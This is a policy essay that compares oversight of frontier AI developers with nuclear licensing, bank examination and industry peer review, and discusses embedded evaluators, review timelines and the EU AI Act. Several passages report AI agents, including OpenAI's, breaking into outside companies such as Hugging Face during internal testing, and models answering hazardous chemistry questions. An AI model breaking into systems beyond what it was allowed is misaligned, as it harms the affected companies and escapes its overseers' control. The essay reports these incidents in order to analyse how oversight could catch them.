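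A revenue test exempts start-ups, as intended, but it also exempts a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but has nothing to sell yet. Anthropic's alternative test of research spending would cover that laboratory. None of the fixed thresholds would cover a small group that downloads an open model and removes its safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

Designation could fill some of these gaps, and the EU's AI Office already has the power to designate. A clause in an early draft of California's law, later dropped, would have let the state's attorney general propose adding smaller developers, subject to the legislature's approval. CSIS describes this process as slower and more democratic than the EU's.

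### How a reactor gets its licence

The two newest reactors at the Vogtle power station in Georgia went through every stage of American licensing. Southern Nuclear, the operating company, applied to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in March 2008 for a combined licence to build and run them. The application described the reactors' design, the earthquakes and floods the site might face, what would happen if equipment failed, and how the company would handle an emergency.

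The commission's staff first checked that the application was complete. Specialists then reviewed each chapter, sent written questions, ran some calculations of their own, and published separate evaluations of the design's safety and its environmental effects. The commission bills applicants by the hour for this work.

A second group of experts then reviewed the staff's work. Congress made the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards a statutory body in 1957 and required it to report publicly on reactor applications. Its members are mostly engineers and scientists from outside the agency. They cannot veto a licence, but if they object to a reactor, the commissioners can approve it only with that objection on the public record.

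After a hearing, the commissioners voted four to one in February 2012 to grant the licence. In a public dissent, the chairman, Gregory Jaczko, objected that the licence did not bind the company to make the safety changes the commission was drawing up after Fukushima.

The licence required each reactor to pass a list of inspections and tests before the company could load fuel. The commission did not confirm that the first reactor had passed them until August 2022. Other licence conditions govern daily operation, including how long a reactor may run with a backup pump out of service before the operators must shut it down.

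To change such a condition, the company has to apply for an amendment. It can make smaller changes to the plant without asking if its engineers show in writing that the change does not raise the chance or the consequences of an accident more than minimally. Inspectors can check those records later. An AI licence would need a similar rule, since developers update their models constantly and no agency could review every update.

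### How safe is safe enough

The Atomic Energy Act requires the commission to find that a reactor will provide "adequate protection" to public health and safety, but does not define the phrase. In practice the commission looks for "reasonable assurance" of adequate protection, which allows some risk. The Supreme Court accepted this standard in 1961. Courts have held that the commission may not weigh cost when it decides what adequate protection requires, but may do so when it considers whether to require more.

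In 1986 the commission tried to define acceptable risk by setting safety goals that compare the risks from a reactor with those people already face. For an average person living within a mile of the plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 per cent of the risk of death from all other accidents. A second goal limits the added risk of fatal cancer for people within ten miles to 0.1 per cent of the risk from other causes.

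The commission put the background risk of accidental death at about 5 in 10,000 a year, so the limit, one-thousandth of that, is 5 in 10 million. Engineers cannot measure anything so rare directly, so the commission later adopted a benchmark that damage to a reactor's core should happen no more than once in 10,000 years of operation. Most such accidents would not kill people nearby, because a thick containment building surrounds the core. Staff assumed that at most one in ten would release a large amount of radiation before people could leave, which gives 1 in 100,000 a year. They put the chance that an average person nearby would then die promptly at about 3 in 100. Multiplying the two gives 3 in 10 million a year, which is within the limit.

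Operating history provides a rough check on these estimates. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima damaged five cores. That is about one damaged core per 4,000 reactor-years, a higher rate than the benchmark, though most of those reactors never had to meet American rules.

A legislature could easily write the same goal for AI. An online model's risks aren't limited to people living nearby, so the exposed population might be the whole United States, about 340 million people. At an annual risk of 1 in 2 million per person, the limit would be about 170 expected deaths a year. If the risk were an attack that killed a million people, its probability would have to stay below about 1 in 6,000 a year.

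Nobody can show that a model meets such a figure. AI developers have no counterpart to the failure records that reactor engineers use, and part of the danger comes from people who will keep looking for whatever the tests missed. In a podcast discussion, *How to Design a Better AI Regulator* (Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), the former US standards official Elham Tabassi said that an AI regulator would have to develop its measurements while using them. She added that once a model has to pass a benchmark before it can go on sale, developers start training for the benchmark. They can also test privately and submit the model only when they know it will pass.

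Secret test questions help a little. A federal testing centre, recently renamed CAISSI, worked with the company Scale AI on a 600-question chemistry test that models should not have seen in training, as described in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Models often identified that a question could have a harmful use and answered it anyway. This finding is useful, but it falls far short of an estimate of how likely someone is to make a weapon.

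The Food and Drug Administration dates its origins to 1906, but Congress did not require manufacturers to prove that their drugs worked until 1962. This complicates Tabassi's contrast between AI and medicine, where she said randomised trials were more or less settled when the agency began. Reactor licensing began in the 1950s, about twenty years before the first full study of accident probabilities. Early reactor regulators relied on engineering judgement, distance from cities and several layers of protection. So a government could license AI models before it could put a number on their risk, but the public would then be trusting the judgement of the people who decide.

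### Did licensing stop nuclear construction?

American utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, and then ordered none for about thirty years. Opponents of AI licensing often cite this as a warning. Rules did change while plants were half built, especially after Three Mile Island, and companies had to tear out finished work while paying interest on their loans. Licensing a new design is still expensive. NuScale, which develops small reactors, said it spent more than $500 million preparing its first design for approval.

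Other causes were at least as strong. Demand for electricity had been growing by about 7 per cent a year, but its growth slowed sharply after the oil shock of 1973. Interest rates also rose. Utilities were already cancelling orders before Three Mile Island. In a 2020 study in *Joule*, Eash-Gates and colleagues found that costs outside the reactor hardware, such as supervising workers, made up over half of the rise in construction costs between 1976 and 1987. Some of that supervision existed to satisfy regulators, so the causes are hard to separate completely.

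The years after 2008 are a clearer test, because the commission approved far more reactors than companies built. It issued combined licences for fourteen, but only the two at Vogtle are running. Those two took about four years to license and more than eleven to build, and their cost roughly doubled to over $30 billion. The owners of two more in South Carolina abandoned them in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. Licensing added time and expense, but it cannot explain why companies that already had licences did not build.

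Congress still had good reason to want faster reviews. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 required the commission to rewrite its mission statement to say that regulation should not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. It also cut hourly fees for advanced reactor applicants and set a 25-month timetable for some applications that reuse an approved design at an existing nuclear site. President Trump went further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, which calls for a final decision within 18 months on any new reactor and within a year on whether an existing one can keep operating.

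Reviews have so far been faster since the order. In December 2025 the commission's staff finished its safety evaluation of a sodium-cooled reactor that TerraPower, a company founded by Bill Gates, plans to build in Wyoming. The evaluation took about 18 months instead of the planned 27, and the commission granted a construction permit in March 2026. Reviews were already speeding up before Trump signed the order. Six days after he signed it, the commission approved an improved NuScale design after a review of less than two years. TerraPower still needs a separate licence to operate, and it will be years before anyone can tell whether the faster reviews missed something.

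### Proposals for reviewing AI models

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared advanced AI models to aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration must certify an airliner's design before it can carry passengers. He wants qualified outsiders to test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers. The model might help with cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, slip out of people's control, or automate AI research, which could make the other three dangers arrive sooner. The government could block or reverse the release of a model if the risk is unacceptable.

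The legislative framework that Anthropic published with the essay offers lawmakers several options, some of them weaker than the comparison with aircraft suggests. Under one, the agency could act only if the company had skipped a required report or evaluation, hired an unsuitable evaluator, given the evaluator too little time or access, or gone ahead with a model that its own assessment or the evaluator's had found to pose a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could not act on its own view of the danger. Under another, it would have to sue, though temporary orders would be available for imminent catastrophes. The framework requires developers to engage an evaluator "regularly" but does not clearly require a finished evaluation before each release. A law built from the weaker options would let a company release a model first and argue about it later, which an aircraft manufacturer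 cannot do.

The caution is there because an official who can withhold permission can also use that power to punish a critic. In March, a federal judge had found in a preliminary ruling that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. The framework would require the agency to treat equally capable models alike and let developers challenge its decisions in court quickly. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the company would be accused of wanting strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The thresholds weaken that charge because they exempt small competitors, but a rival would face the full burden of the rules just as it became a serious competitor. OpenAI had published its own plan eight days earlier, but the evaluator in that plan could not block a release, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic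 Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out.

Sam Altman of OpenAI has put more weight on international rules. He said at a summit in February 2026 that the world may need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for AI, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). In a July article quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), he proposed a forum led by the United States to set standards, analyse risks impartially and make the technology available to countries and companies that follow the rules. The bargain resembles the nuclear one, in which countries accepted inspections and got help with civilian power. But national regulators license reactors, not the IAEA, so a forum on its model would still leave each government to decide who may release which AI systems. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, by Hall and several co-authors, called the proposal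 better than leaving every country to improvise. They want a global agency because they think the technology is too important to leave to a few companies or powerful states.

The Trump administration chose a voluntary review. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a classified test of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. A model that scores high enough becomes a "covered frontier model". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that the government then asks the developer for up to 30 days to examine the model before other trusted partners receive it. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an earlier draft had asked for 90 days and that the final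 order creates no licensing requirement.

Companies may feel more pressure to take part than the word "voluntary" suggests. Vinh Nguyen, former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, told Klonick and colleagues that many people in the industry regard the review as mandatory. The export order against Anthropic, issued ten days after Trump signed this one, showed what the government could do when a company's model worried officials. Formally, though, a developer can submit a model, be told it is dangerous and still release it on the thirty-first day, whereas a reactor company must keep waiting if the commission has not responded. Hatheway (2026) made this objection to an earlier version of the plan in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, arguing that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight.

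Keeping the framework's rules secret is harder to defend than making it voluntary. The White House finalised the detailed rules in August and still had not published them on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Large developers had seen them, but *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that most open-source developers had not. A coalition from the left and the right was asking for the rules to be published. The head of the National Security Agency sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because nobody outside can catch a mistake, and recommends independent assessors from federally funded research centres.

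MetLife won its case because it could hold the council to published guidance. A developer that disagrees with a classified score has much less basis for a challenge, and a citizen who fears that the agency has passed a dangerous model has none. The questions in a cyber test may have to stay secret, because attackers could learn from them and developers could train models to pass them. But the agency could publish the definition of a covered model, the procedure and a short statement of each result without revealing much that attackers or developers could exploit.

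Some critics would rather have no government gatekeeper. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* praises a later White House agreement that lets companies choose their own auditors, arguing that rules written in advance can be too rigid for a fast-changing technology. It concedes that the agreement leaves unclear when the government may step in. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed an industry-funded standards body that would also review models for up to 30 days before release.

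### Thirty days against seven weeks

Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of capability. The median model to reach the top of that index stayed there for 49 days. A developer that holds a finished model for a 30-day review while its rivals keep releasing theirs could therefore lose about 30 of its 49 days in the lead. Under the original draft, which set a 90-day review, rivals would have overtaken a typical leader before its release.

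If every developer waits the same 30 days, however, all releases move back together and the leads stay about as long as before. Customers get each model a month later, which is a real drawback, but no company loses its place by cooperating. This is a good argument for making a review compulsory, because a voluntary one puts the developer that agrees to it at a disadvantage, and the pressure to refuse is greatest when competitors are close. Companies can also reduce the delay by letting officials start the review while their own final tests are still running.

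An 18-month reactor review is less than 4 per cent as long as the 40-year licence it supports. A reactor regulator can therefore do one thorough review and then watch for changes, but an AI review of that length would outlast several models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* similarly argues that certification at a single moment fails for systems that change between measurements.

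### Why release comes too late

Each of these reviews is triggered mainly by a model's release. By then employees may have used the model for months. A thief who copied the weights during that time would get the same model that is later released, perhaps without the safeguards. A company can also use an unreleased model to write code and run experiments for the next one, so the riskiest capability may never go on sale. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government finalised its tests only weeks after rogue AI agents had broken into outside companies. The breaches occurred while developers were running agents in their own security tests, which a review triggered by release would not have covered.

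Anthropic partly accepts the point. Its framework would require developers to publish a risk report at least every six months, covering any model in internal use that is substantially riskier than those they sell. But six months is long compared with leads of seven weeks, and a report does not stop anyone from using the model in the meantime.

Registration would be a lighter requirement than a licence. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, propose that developers enter each qualifying model in a confidential government database, with its size, training compute and test results. They compare this with the European chemicals register, which covers substances that a company makes or imports in quantities above one tonne a year. Officials would at least know which models exist, except those that developers keep for themselves, because the proposed deadline for registering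 is again public release.

Belfield suggests starting oversight before training. Companies would first notify the government of a planned run, later submit a structured argument that it was acceptably safe, and eventually perhaps need approval, as they already do for rocket launches. The government could enforce this by denying uncooperative companies access to large concentrations of advanced chips. But nobody can know exactly what a model will be able to do until it exists, so an official who had to decide before training might refuse harmless projects or approve almost anything.

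Nuclear regulators deal with a similar uncertainty by licensing reactors in stages. They decide whether to permit construction based on the design and the site, and whether to permit fuel loading based on tests of the finished plant. For AI, a company could show before a large training run that it can protect the weights and stop the run. It would test the model for dangerous capabilities before employees could use it freely or connect it to outside systems, and test the safeguards before the public got access. Most of the delay would then come while the company was still working on the model. Officials would need to know about training runs and internal use as they happened, and companies publish their documents too late for that.

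## Inspectors inside the company

Officials need someone they trust inside a company to follow its training runs and internal tests as they happen. Nuclear and bank regulators met this need by placing their own staff in the companies they oversee. In autumn 2026, two frontier AI developers also began letting outsiders work in their offices, but only by invitation and without legal powers.

### Inspectors at the reactor

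The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed resident inspectors at American power reactors since 1978. The NRC says each plant has at least two, who visit the control room, read the operators' logs and watch staff run the equipment. Specialists from regional offices carry out another 10 to 25 routine inspections at each plant every year, according to the NRC's *Reactor Inspection Basics*.

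A federal regulation, reproduced by FindLaw, requires a nuclear plant's owner to give inspectors office space and "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". Plant staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived. Nuclear companies pay fees that cover most of the regulator's budget, but they cannot choose their inspectors or withhold the money after a bad report.

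Inspectors usually live near the plant, so the agency tries to keep them from becoming too close to plant staff. It discourages them from attending social events with plant employees and limits them to seven years at one plant (NRC, 2022). In the 1990s the limit was five years. NRC staff thought the shorter limit had helped keep inspectors objective, but they were already planning to test a longer one because experience at a plant is also valuable (NRC, 1997).

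Inspectors grade most of their findings by colour, according to how much the problem raised the estimated yearly chance of damage to the reactor's core. Green means an increase of less than 1 in a million, white up to 1 in 100,000, yellow up to 1 in 10,000, and red anything higher.

The grade largely determines the agency's next step. After a green finding, the company fixes the problem itself, and inspectors check the repair during their normal rounds. After a white finding, extra inspectors check whether the company has understood the cause. After a red finding, a large team examines how the company runs the whole plant, and the agency can order a shutdown if it loses confidence in the owner. Anyone can look up a plant's grades on the agency's website. AI inspectors have no such probabilities, but they could still grade how seriously a company had broken its own safety rules.

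### Examiners at the bank

Bank examiners review a bank's loans, its cash, and how its managers control risk. They rate its capital, asset quality, management, earnings, ability to meet withdrawals and exposure to market changes from 1 (best) to 5, and then give the bank an overall rating. A dedicated team examines each of the largest banks year-round.

The law forbids a bank to reveal its ratings because news of a bad one could start a run. But this secrecy also keeps depositors and voters from finding out whether the examiners are doing their job until a bank has failed. Secrecy would be harder to justify for most findings about an AI company, because it has no depositors who could start a run, although publishing an unfixed flaw in a model's safeguards would help attackers.

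When Federal Reserve examiners find a problem, they usually record it as a "matter requiring attention", or as one requiring immediate attention if it is urgent. The bank's board then has to correct it by a deadline. If the bank does too little, officials can negotiate a confidential agreement with it, then issue a public order that a court will enforce. An order can stop the bank from growing or remove its managers. Officials have wide discretion over when to move from one step to the next. A 1991 law sets deadlines for dealing with failing banks, but these depend on a bank's capital, which often looks healthy until very late.

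### The hole at Davis-Besse

In early 2001 engineers at a plant in South Carolina found dangerous cracks in the metal tubes that carry control rods through the lid of the reactor vessel. If such a tube broke off, cooling water would escape. The NRC wanted the most vulnerable plants to check their tubes by the end of that year. FirstEnergy, the owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait for a refuelling stop planned for late March 2002. The agency prepared an order to shut the reactor by 31 December, then shelved it and let the plant run until 16 February, according to NIRS, an anti-nuclear campaign group.

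The inspection found cracked tubes and, on 7 March, a cavity in the lid the size of a pineapple. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, calls the damage the most serious safety issue at an American commercial reactor since Three Mile Island. Nuclear Engineering International reported that boric acid in the leaking coolant had corroded about six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick held back water at about 150 times atmospheric pressure.

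The NRC's inspector general, an independent watchdog inside the agency, investigated the delay. His report of December 2002 concluded that the agency had made its decision largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. It also said that the agency seemed to want absolute proof of danger before closing a plant, although the law allowed it to close one whenever it lacked reasonable assurance of safety. The commissioners were furious, and their chairman's reply to the inspector general, *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (Meserve, 2003), called one of the five findings partly correct and the others "unjustified, unfair, and misleading".

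GAO agreed with the inspector general on the main point. It found that the agency had underestimated the risk of letting the reactor run, and that even this low estimate exceeded the level the agency normally accepted.

The commissioners had a case that the delay received too much attention, because it lasted only about seven weeks and the agency's own inspection team found evidence that the corrosion dated from 1998 or earlier. During a refuelling stop in 2000, a resident inspector saw a photograph, reproduced by GAO, of rust and boric acid on the lid. The NRC considered FirstEnergy a good operator and therefore asked fewer questions. An NRC task force later concluded that the agency had failed to put together information it already had, according to *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, an Energy Department summary. The plant's own workers found the hole, and the agency graded the failure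 red a year later, in 2003.

### Thirty-one open findings

Silicon Valley Bank's assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021. It put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. In its review of the bank's failure, the Federal Reserve (2023) found that its own supervisors, as well as the bank's managers, had not acted forcefully enough.

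In late 2021 examiners issued six findings about how the bank planned for a rush of withdrawals, but they still rated its ability to meet them as satisfactory. In May 2022 they criticised the board's oversight and the bank's risk management. They had noticed weaknesses in how the bank handled interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but issued no finding on them until November 2022. By then the bank had breached its own limit for that risk, and its managers had responded by changing the model's assumptions about how long customers would keep their deposits, which brought the risk back within the limit only on paper.

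That August, supervisors lowered the bank's management rating and began drafting a confidential agreement requiring improvements. They had not delivered it when the bank failed the next March with 31 open findings, about three times as many as its peers. The failure cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion, according to the Federal Reserve's inspector general, as quoted by beSpacific.

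The review gives two explanations for the slow response. The number of Federal Reserve supervisors fell by 3 per cent between 2016 and 2022, while the banking sector's assets grew by 37 per cent. Staff also told the reviewers that a policy change had put pressure on them to spare banks unnecessary work and to collect more evidence before reaching a conclusion. *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, a post on bankregblog, describes the conclusions about this change as the most interesting in the review and the most vague. They depend heavily on interviews, and Michael Barr, who led the review, was judging policies he had inherited from a predecessor with a different view of regulation. The long delay over the agreement is firmer evidence, because it appears in the supervisors' own records.

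### Deference in New York

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises several of the largest American banks. After the 2008 crisis its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its examiners had not done more. His confidential 2009 report described a culture in which staff deferred to the banks, feared contradicting their superiors and softened their conclusions until everyone could agree. One employee told him that new examiners began siding with the bank within weeks. The public saw the report only because a commission investigating the crisis released it in 2011.

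Beim had recommended hiring people who would speak up. In late 2011 the New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, as one of a group of new specialist examiners, assigned her to Goldman Sachs, and dismissed her seven months later. Segarra said her superiors had pressed her to change her finding that Goldman had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied dismissing her for her findings, and a federal judge rejected her lawsuit on legal grounds without deciding whose account was right.

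Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings. ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published extracts in 2014. In one, a senior supervisor described a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander as "legal but shady". His team then raised it with Goldman so gently that the bank had little to answer. Segarra chose what to record and journalists chose what to broadcast, so the extracts cannot show how often this happened, but they match what Beim had heard from other employees two years before she arrived.

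### Seeing, acting and having the power

Inspection can fail because inspectors do not see the danger, because they see it and do not act, or because they have no authority to act. These failures have different remedies. At Davis-Besse the NRC missed years of corrosion, which better training or a second look at the photograph might have revealed. More examiners might have found problems at Silicon Valley Bank sooner, but supervisors already had 31 findings on file, so a lack of information was not the main problem.

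Agencies that see a danger but do not act on it need rules that make inaction harder. The NRC's inspector general and the Federal Reserve's reviewers both described staff who thought they needed strong proof before imposing costs on a company. A law can shift the burden of proof to the company, requiring it to show by a fixed date that it has corrected a serious problem that inspectors found, or to stop the activity involved. Officials could still grant an extension, but they would have to sign it and publish their reasons.

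From 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission inspected the parent companies of Wall Street's five largest investment banks under a voluntary programme, because it had clear legal power only over their brokerage businesses. Three of the five failed or were sold in 2008. The commission's chairman, Christopher Cox, closed the programme that September and said the crisis had shown that "voluntary regulation does not work". The commission's inspector general found that staff had seen warning signs at Bear Stearns, one of the five, and had done little about them, so weak legal powers were only part of the explanation.

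### Evaluators inside AI companies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access close to that of its employees. The evaluators would check whether the company was following its own safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. On the same day, Sam Altman promised in a post that OpenAI would do likewise (quoted in Financial Express, *'We must slow the pace'*, 2026).

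Earlier outside tests had mostly covered finished models shortly before release. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that pre-release tests could not have caught this incident because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deception, had an interest in this conclusion because it wanted to become an embedded evaluator. The argument is still sound, because such tests, like any review triggered by release, come too late to catch problems that arise during development.

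Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had started work inside the company. Six METR employees have company laptops, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged documents or the details of model architecture.

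OpenAI announced a more limited programme a month later, with four organisations. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing the company's alignment tests, which check whether models behave as their developers intend. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access "is not comparable to" an employee's. A team of six from Apollo will work at the company for four months. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

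In both programmes, the company being assessed chooses who assesses it. OpenAI also approves the individual members of Transluce's team, though it says it screens them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce is taking no payment for the work beyond computing and equipment. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it does not urgently need a developer's money. But a developer can still decline to invite an evaluator back, ending the access its research depends on. David Victor, who advises the nuclear industry's own peer-review body, wrote in the Los Angeles Times that embedded evaluators lack the independence such a system needs.

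Access to people matters as much as access to files, since an employee can point out a problem that an outsider wouldn't know to look for. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues. At OpenAI, Apollo's team must involve the company before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal chat. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

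Even inspectors with complete access would leave a great deal unread. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory, and that large banks get whole teams of examiners. Three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI had a total of six days on site. They gave much of the reading to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI, but the researchers themselves had acknowledged this limit.

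The inspection arrangements differ most in their rules on publication. Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, but it can require METR to remove narrowly defined kinds of information, and METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a removal. OpenAI may ask Transluce to remove any non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models that pre-release inspection most needs to cover. OpenAI's terms do let both Transluce and Apollo explain publicly how the restrictions affected their conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo can publish what an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes that it falls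 short of Altman's promise, and Transluce's description of its access supports that conclusion.

### What a public inspector can do

Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to the examiners that regulators place in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison is fair in terms of what METR can see. Unlike a bank examiner, METR can publish its conclusions, but it doesn't work for an agency that can make the company change.

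The European Commission, the EU's executive, has had enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents and information from a model's developer, and it can fine a company that refuses or gives a misleading answer. If the answers are insufficient, or if it is investigating an EU-wide risk, it can test the model and require access to the source code. It can then ask the developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. Fines for non-compliance can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

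| | Resident nuclear inspectors | Bank examiners | METR at Anthropic | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Federal regulation | Federal and state law | Agreement with the company | EU law |
| Who selects the inspectors | The agency | The agency | Anthropic chose METR | The Commission |
| What the public sees | Most findings and grades | Formal orders, but not ratings | METR's reports, with limited redactions | What the Commission publishes, with trade secrets protected |
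| Who can order a stop | The agency | The agency | Only Anthropic | The Commission, for models on the European market |

METR therefore depends on Anthropic for its access and for any action on what it finds. If METR found that a training run was dangerous, it could warn managers and later the public, but could not stop the run. Transluce can take its concerns to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can delay a release. The committee is a real check on OpenAI's managers, but it is part of the organisation under review. A public authority can go to court instead. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face break-in and 79 other incidents.

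The Commission has the authority that private evaluators lack, but it sees less from day to day. The AI Act does not station Commission officials inside companies, so they have to know enough to ask for the right document or test. Embedded evaluators could notice a problem in a training run months before the Commission thought to ask about it. Withdrawing a model from the European market also would not stop a Californian company from using it in its own research.

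The usual objection to public inspectors is that they are hard to hire. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, expects government agencies to struggle to find enough people who understand these systems. The AI Act partly addresses this by letting the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. An American law could let an agency appoint organisations such as METR in the same way. The agency would choose and pay the evaluators and guarantee their access, so a company could no longer end an inspection by withdrawing an invitation. The agency would also receive the findings without redactions and have to respond to a serious finding by a fixed date.

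## Industry bodies that police their own members

Many of the people best able to inspect a frontier AI company work for its competitors. The nuclear and stockbroking industries had the same problem, and companies in each formed a joint body to inspect its members. The nuclear body works in private and relies mostly on embarrassment. The brokers' body makes binding rules under a government agency's supervision and can put a member out of business. In 2026 the head of Google DeepMind and the US Treasury secretary both backed an AI regulator modelled on the brokers' body.

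### Reactor owners inspecting each other

The presidential commission on the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards. By the end of that year the companies that ran American reactors had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. Its first president, Eugene Wilkinson, had commanded the first nuclear submarine, and he hired many other navy veterans.

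About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for roughly two weeks. The team includes INPO staff and engineers on loan from other companies' plants. They watch operators at work, follow repairs and question managers. NRC inspectors mainly check whether a plant meets its licence conditions, but INPO's team compares it with the best-run plants in the country and grades it from 1 (best) to 5.

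INPO's president reveals the grades, company by company, at a closed annual meeting of chief executives, and INPO does not publish them. A bad grade also raises a company's insurance premiums, because the insurer that the companies jointly own takes the grades into account.

The political scientist Joseph Rees studied INPO's early years in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). He argued that it worked because executives believed another serious accident anywhere could close everyone's reactors, since the public would not distinguish good operators from bad ones. Each executive therefore had a reason to care how the others ran their plants. Most of the companies were also local monopolies, so they lost no customers by teaching one another to run reactors better. Rees thought peer pressure worked partly because executives who ignored INPO knew that the NRC could shut their plants.

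In his Los Angeles Times article, David Victor, who sits on INPO's advisory board, distinguishes two jobs of regulation: learning about new risks and how to avoid them, and imposing binding rules and penalties. INPO does the first. He thinks that INPO succeeded because the industry supplied the best experts, and that reviewers who don't know what to look for can do more harm than good.

The typical American reactor shut down automatically about seven times in 1980 and less than once a year by 2000. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) tracked these shutdowns and pressed its members to reduce them, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was tightening its own rules over the same period, so it is unclear how much INPO contributed. INPO's teams also visited the Davis-Besse plant during the years when acid was corroding the reactor's lid, and they missed the damage, as did the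 NRC.

### What it took to change Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric ran two reactors at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. INPO criticised the plant repeatedly in the 1980s and took its complaints to the company's senior managers, who promised improvements, but little changed. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered both reactors to shut down after learning that operators had slept and played video games on duty. The NRC had never before closed a plant because of its operators' behaviour.

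INPO became much blunter in January 1988, when its president, Zack Pate, sent the company a letter that blamed senior management for the plant's condition and called it an embarrassment to the industry and the nation. Within months the company's chief executive and its president had both left. The NRC fined the company $1.25 million, and neither reactor ran again until 1989.

INPO had identified the problem years before the NRC acted, which is good evidence for peer inspection. But its warnings didn't persuade managers who were willing to put up with private criticism. It took a public agency, the NRC, to shut down the reactors, and the warnings became far harder to ignore once the reactors had stopped earning money. Meanwhile, people living near Peach Bottom had no way of knowing that the industry's own experts thought badly of the plant.

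### The price of candour

In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group founded by Ralph Nader, asked the NRC for reports that INPO had written on safety incidents and their causes. INPO had given the agency copies on condition that it would not release them without permission. The NRC refused, and the group sued under the Freedom of Information Act.

In *Critical Mass v. NRC* (1992), the D.C. Circuit ruled for the agency by seven votes to four. The majority held that commercial information that a company voluntarily gives the government stays confidential if the company would not customarily release it to the public. It accepted that INPO's members would be less frank if outsiders could read what they said. Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg objected in dissent that the new test let a company make information confidential largely by habitually withholding it.

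If the NRC had used its legal powers to demand the reports, the test for withholding them would have been stricter. The majority replied that the act did not require an agency to use its powers in the way that would tell the public most. In 2019 the Supreme Court made secrecy easier still by extending similar protection to commercial information that companies have to hand over, at least if they keep it private and the government has promised to do the same.

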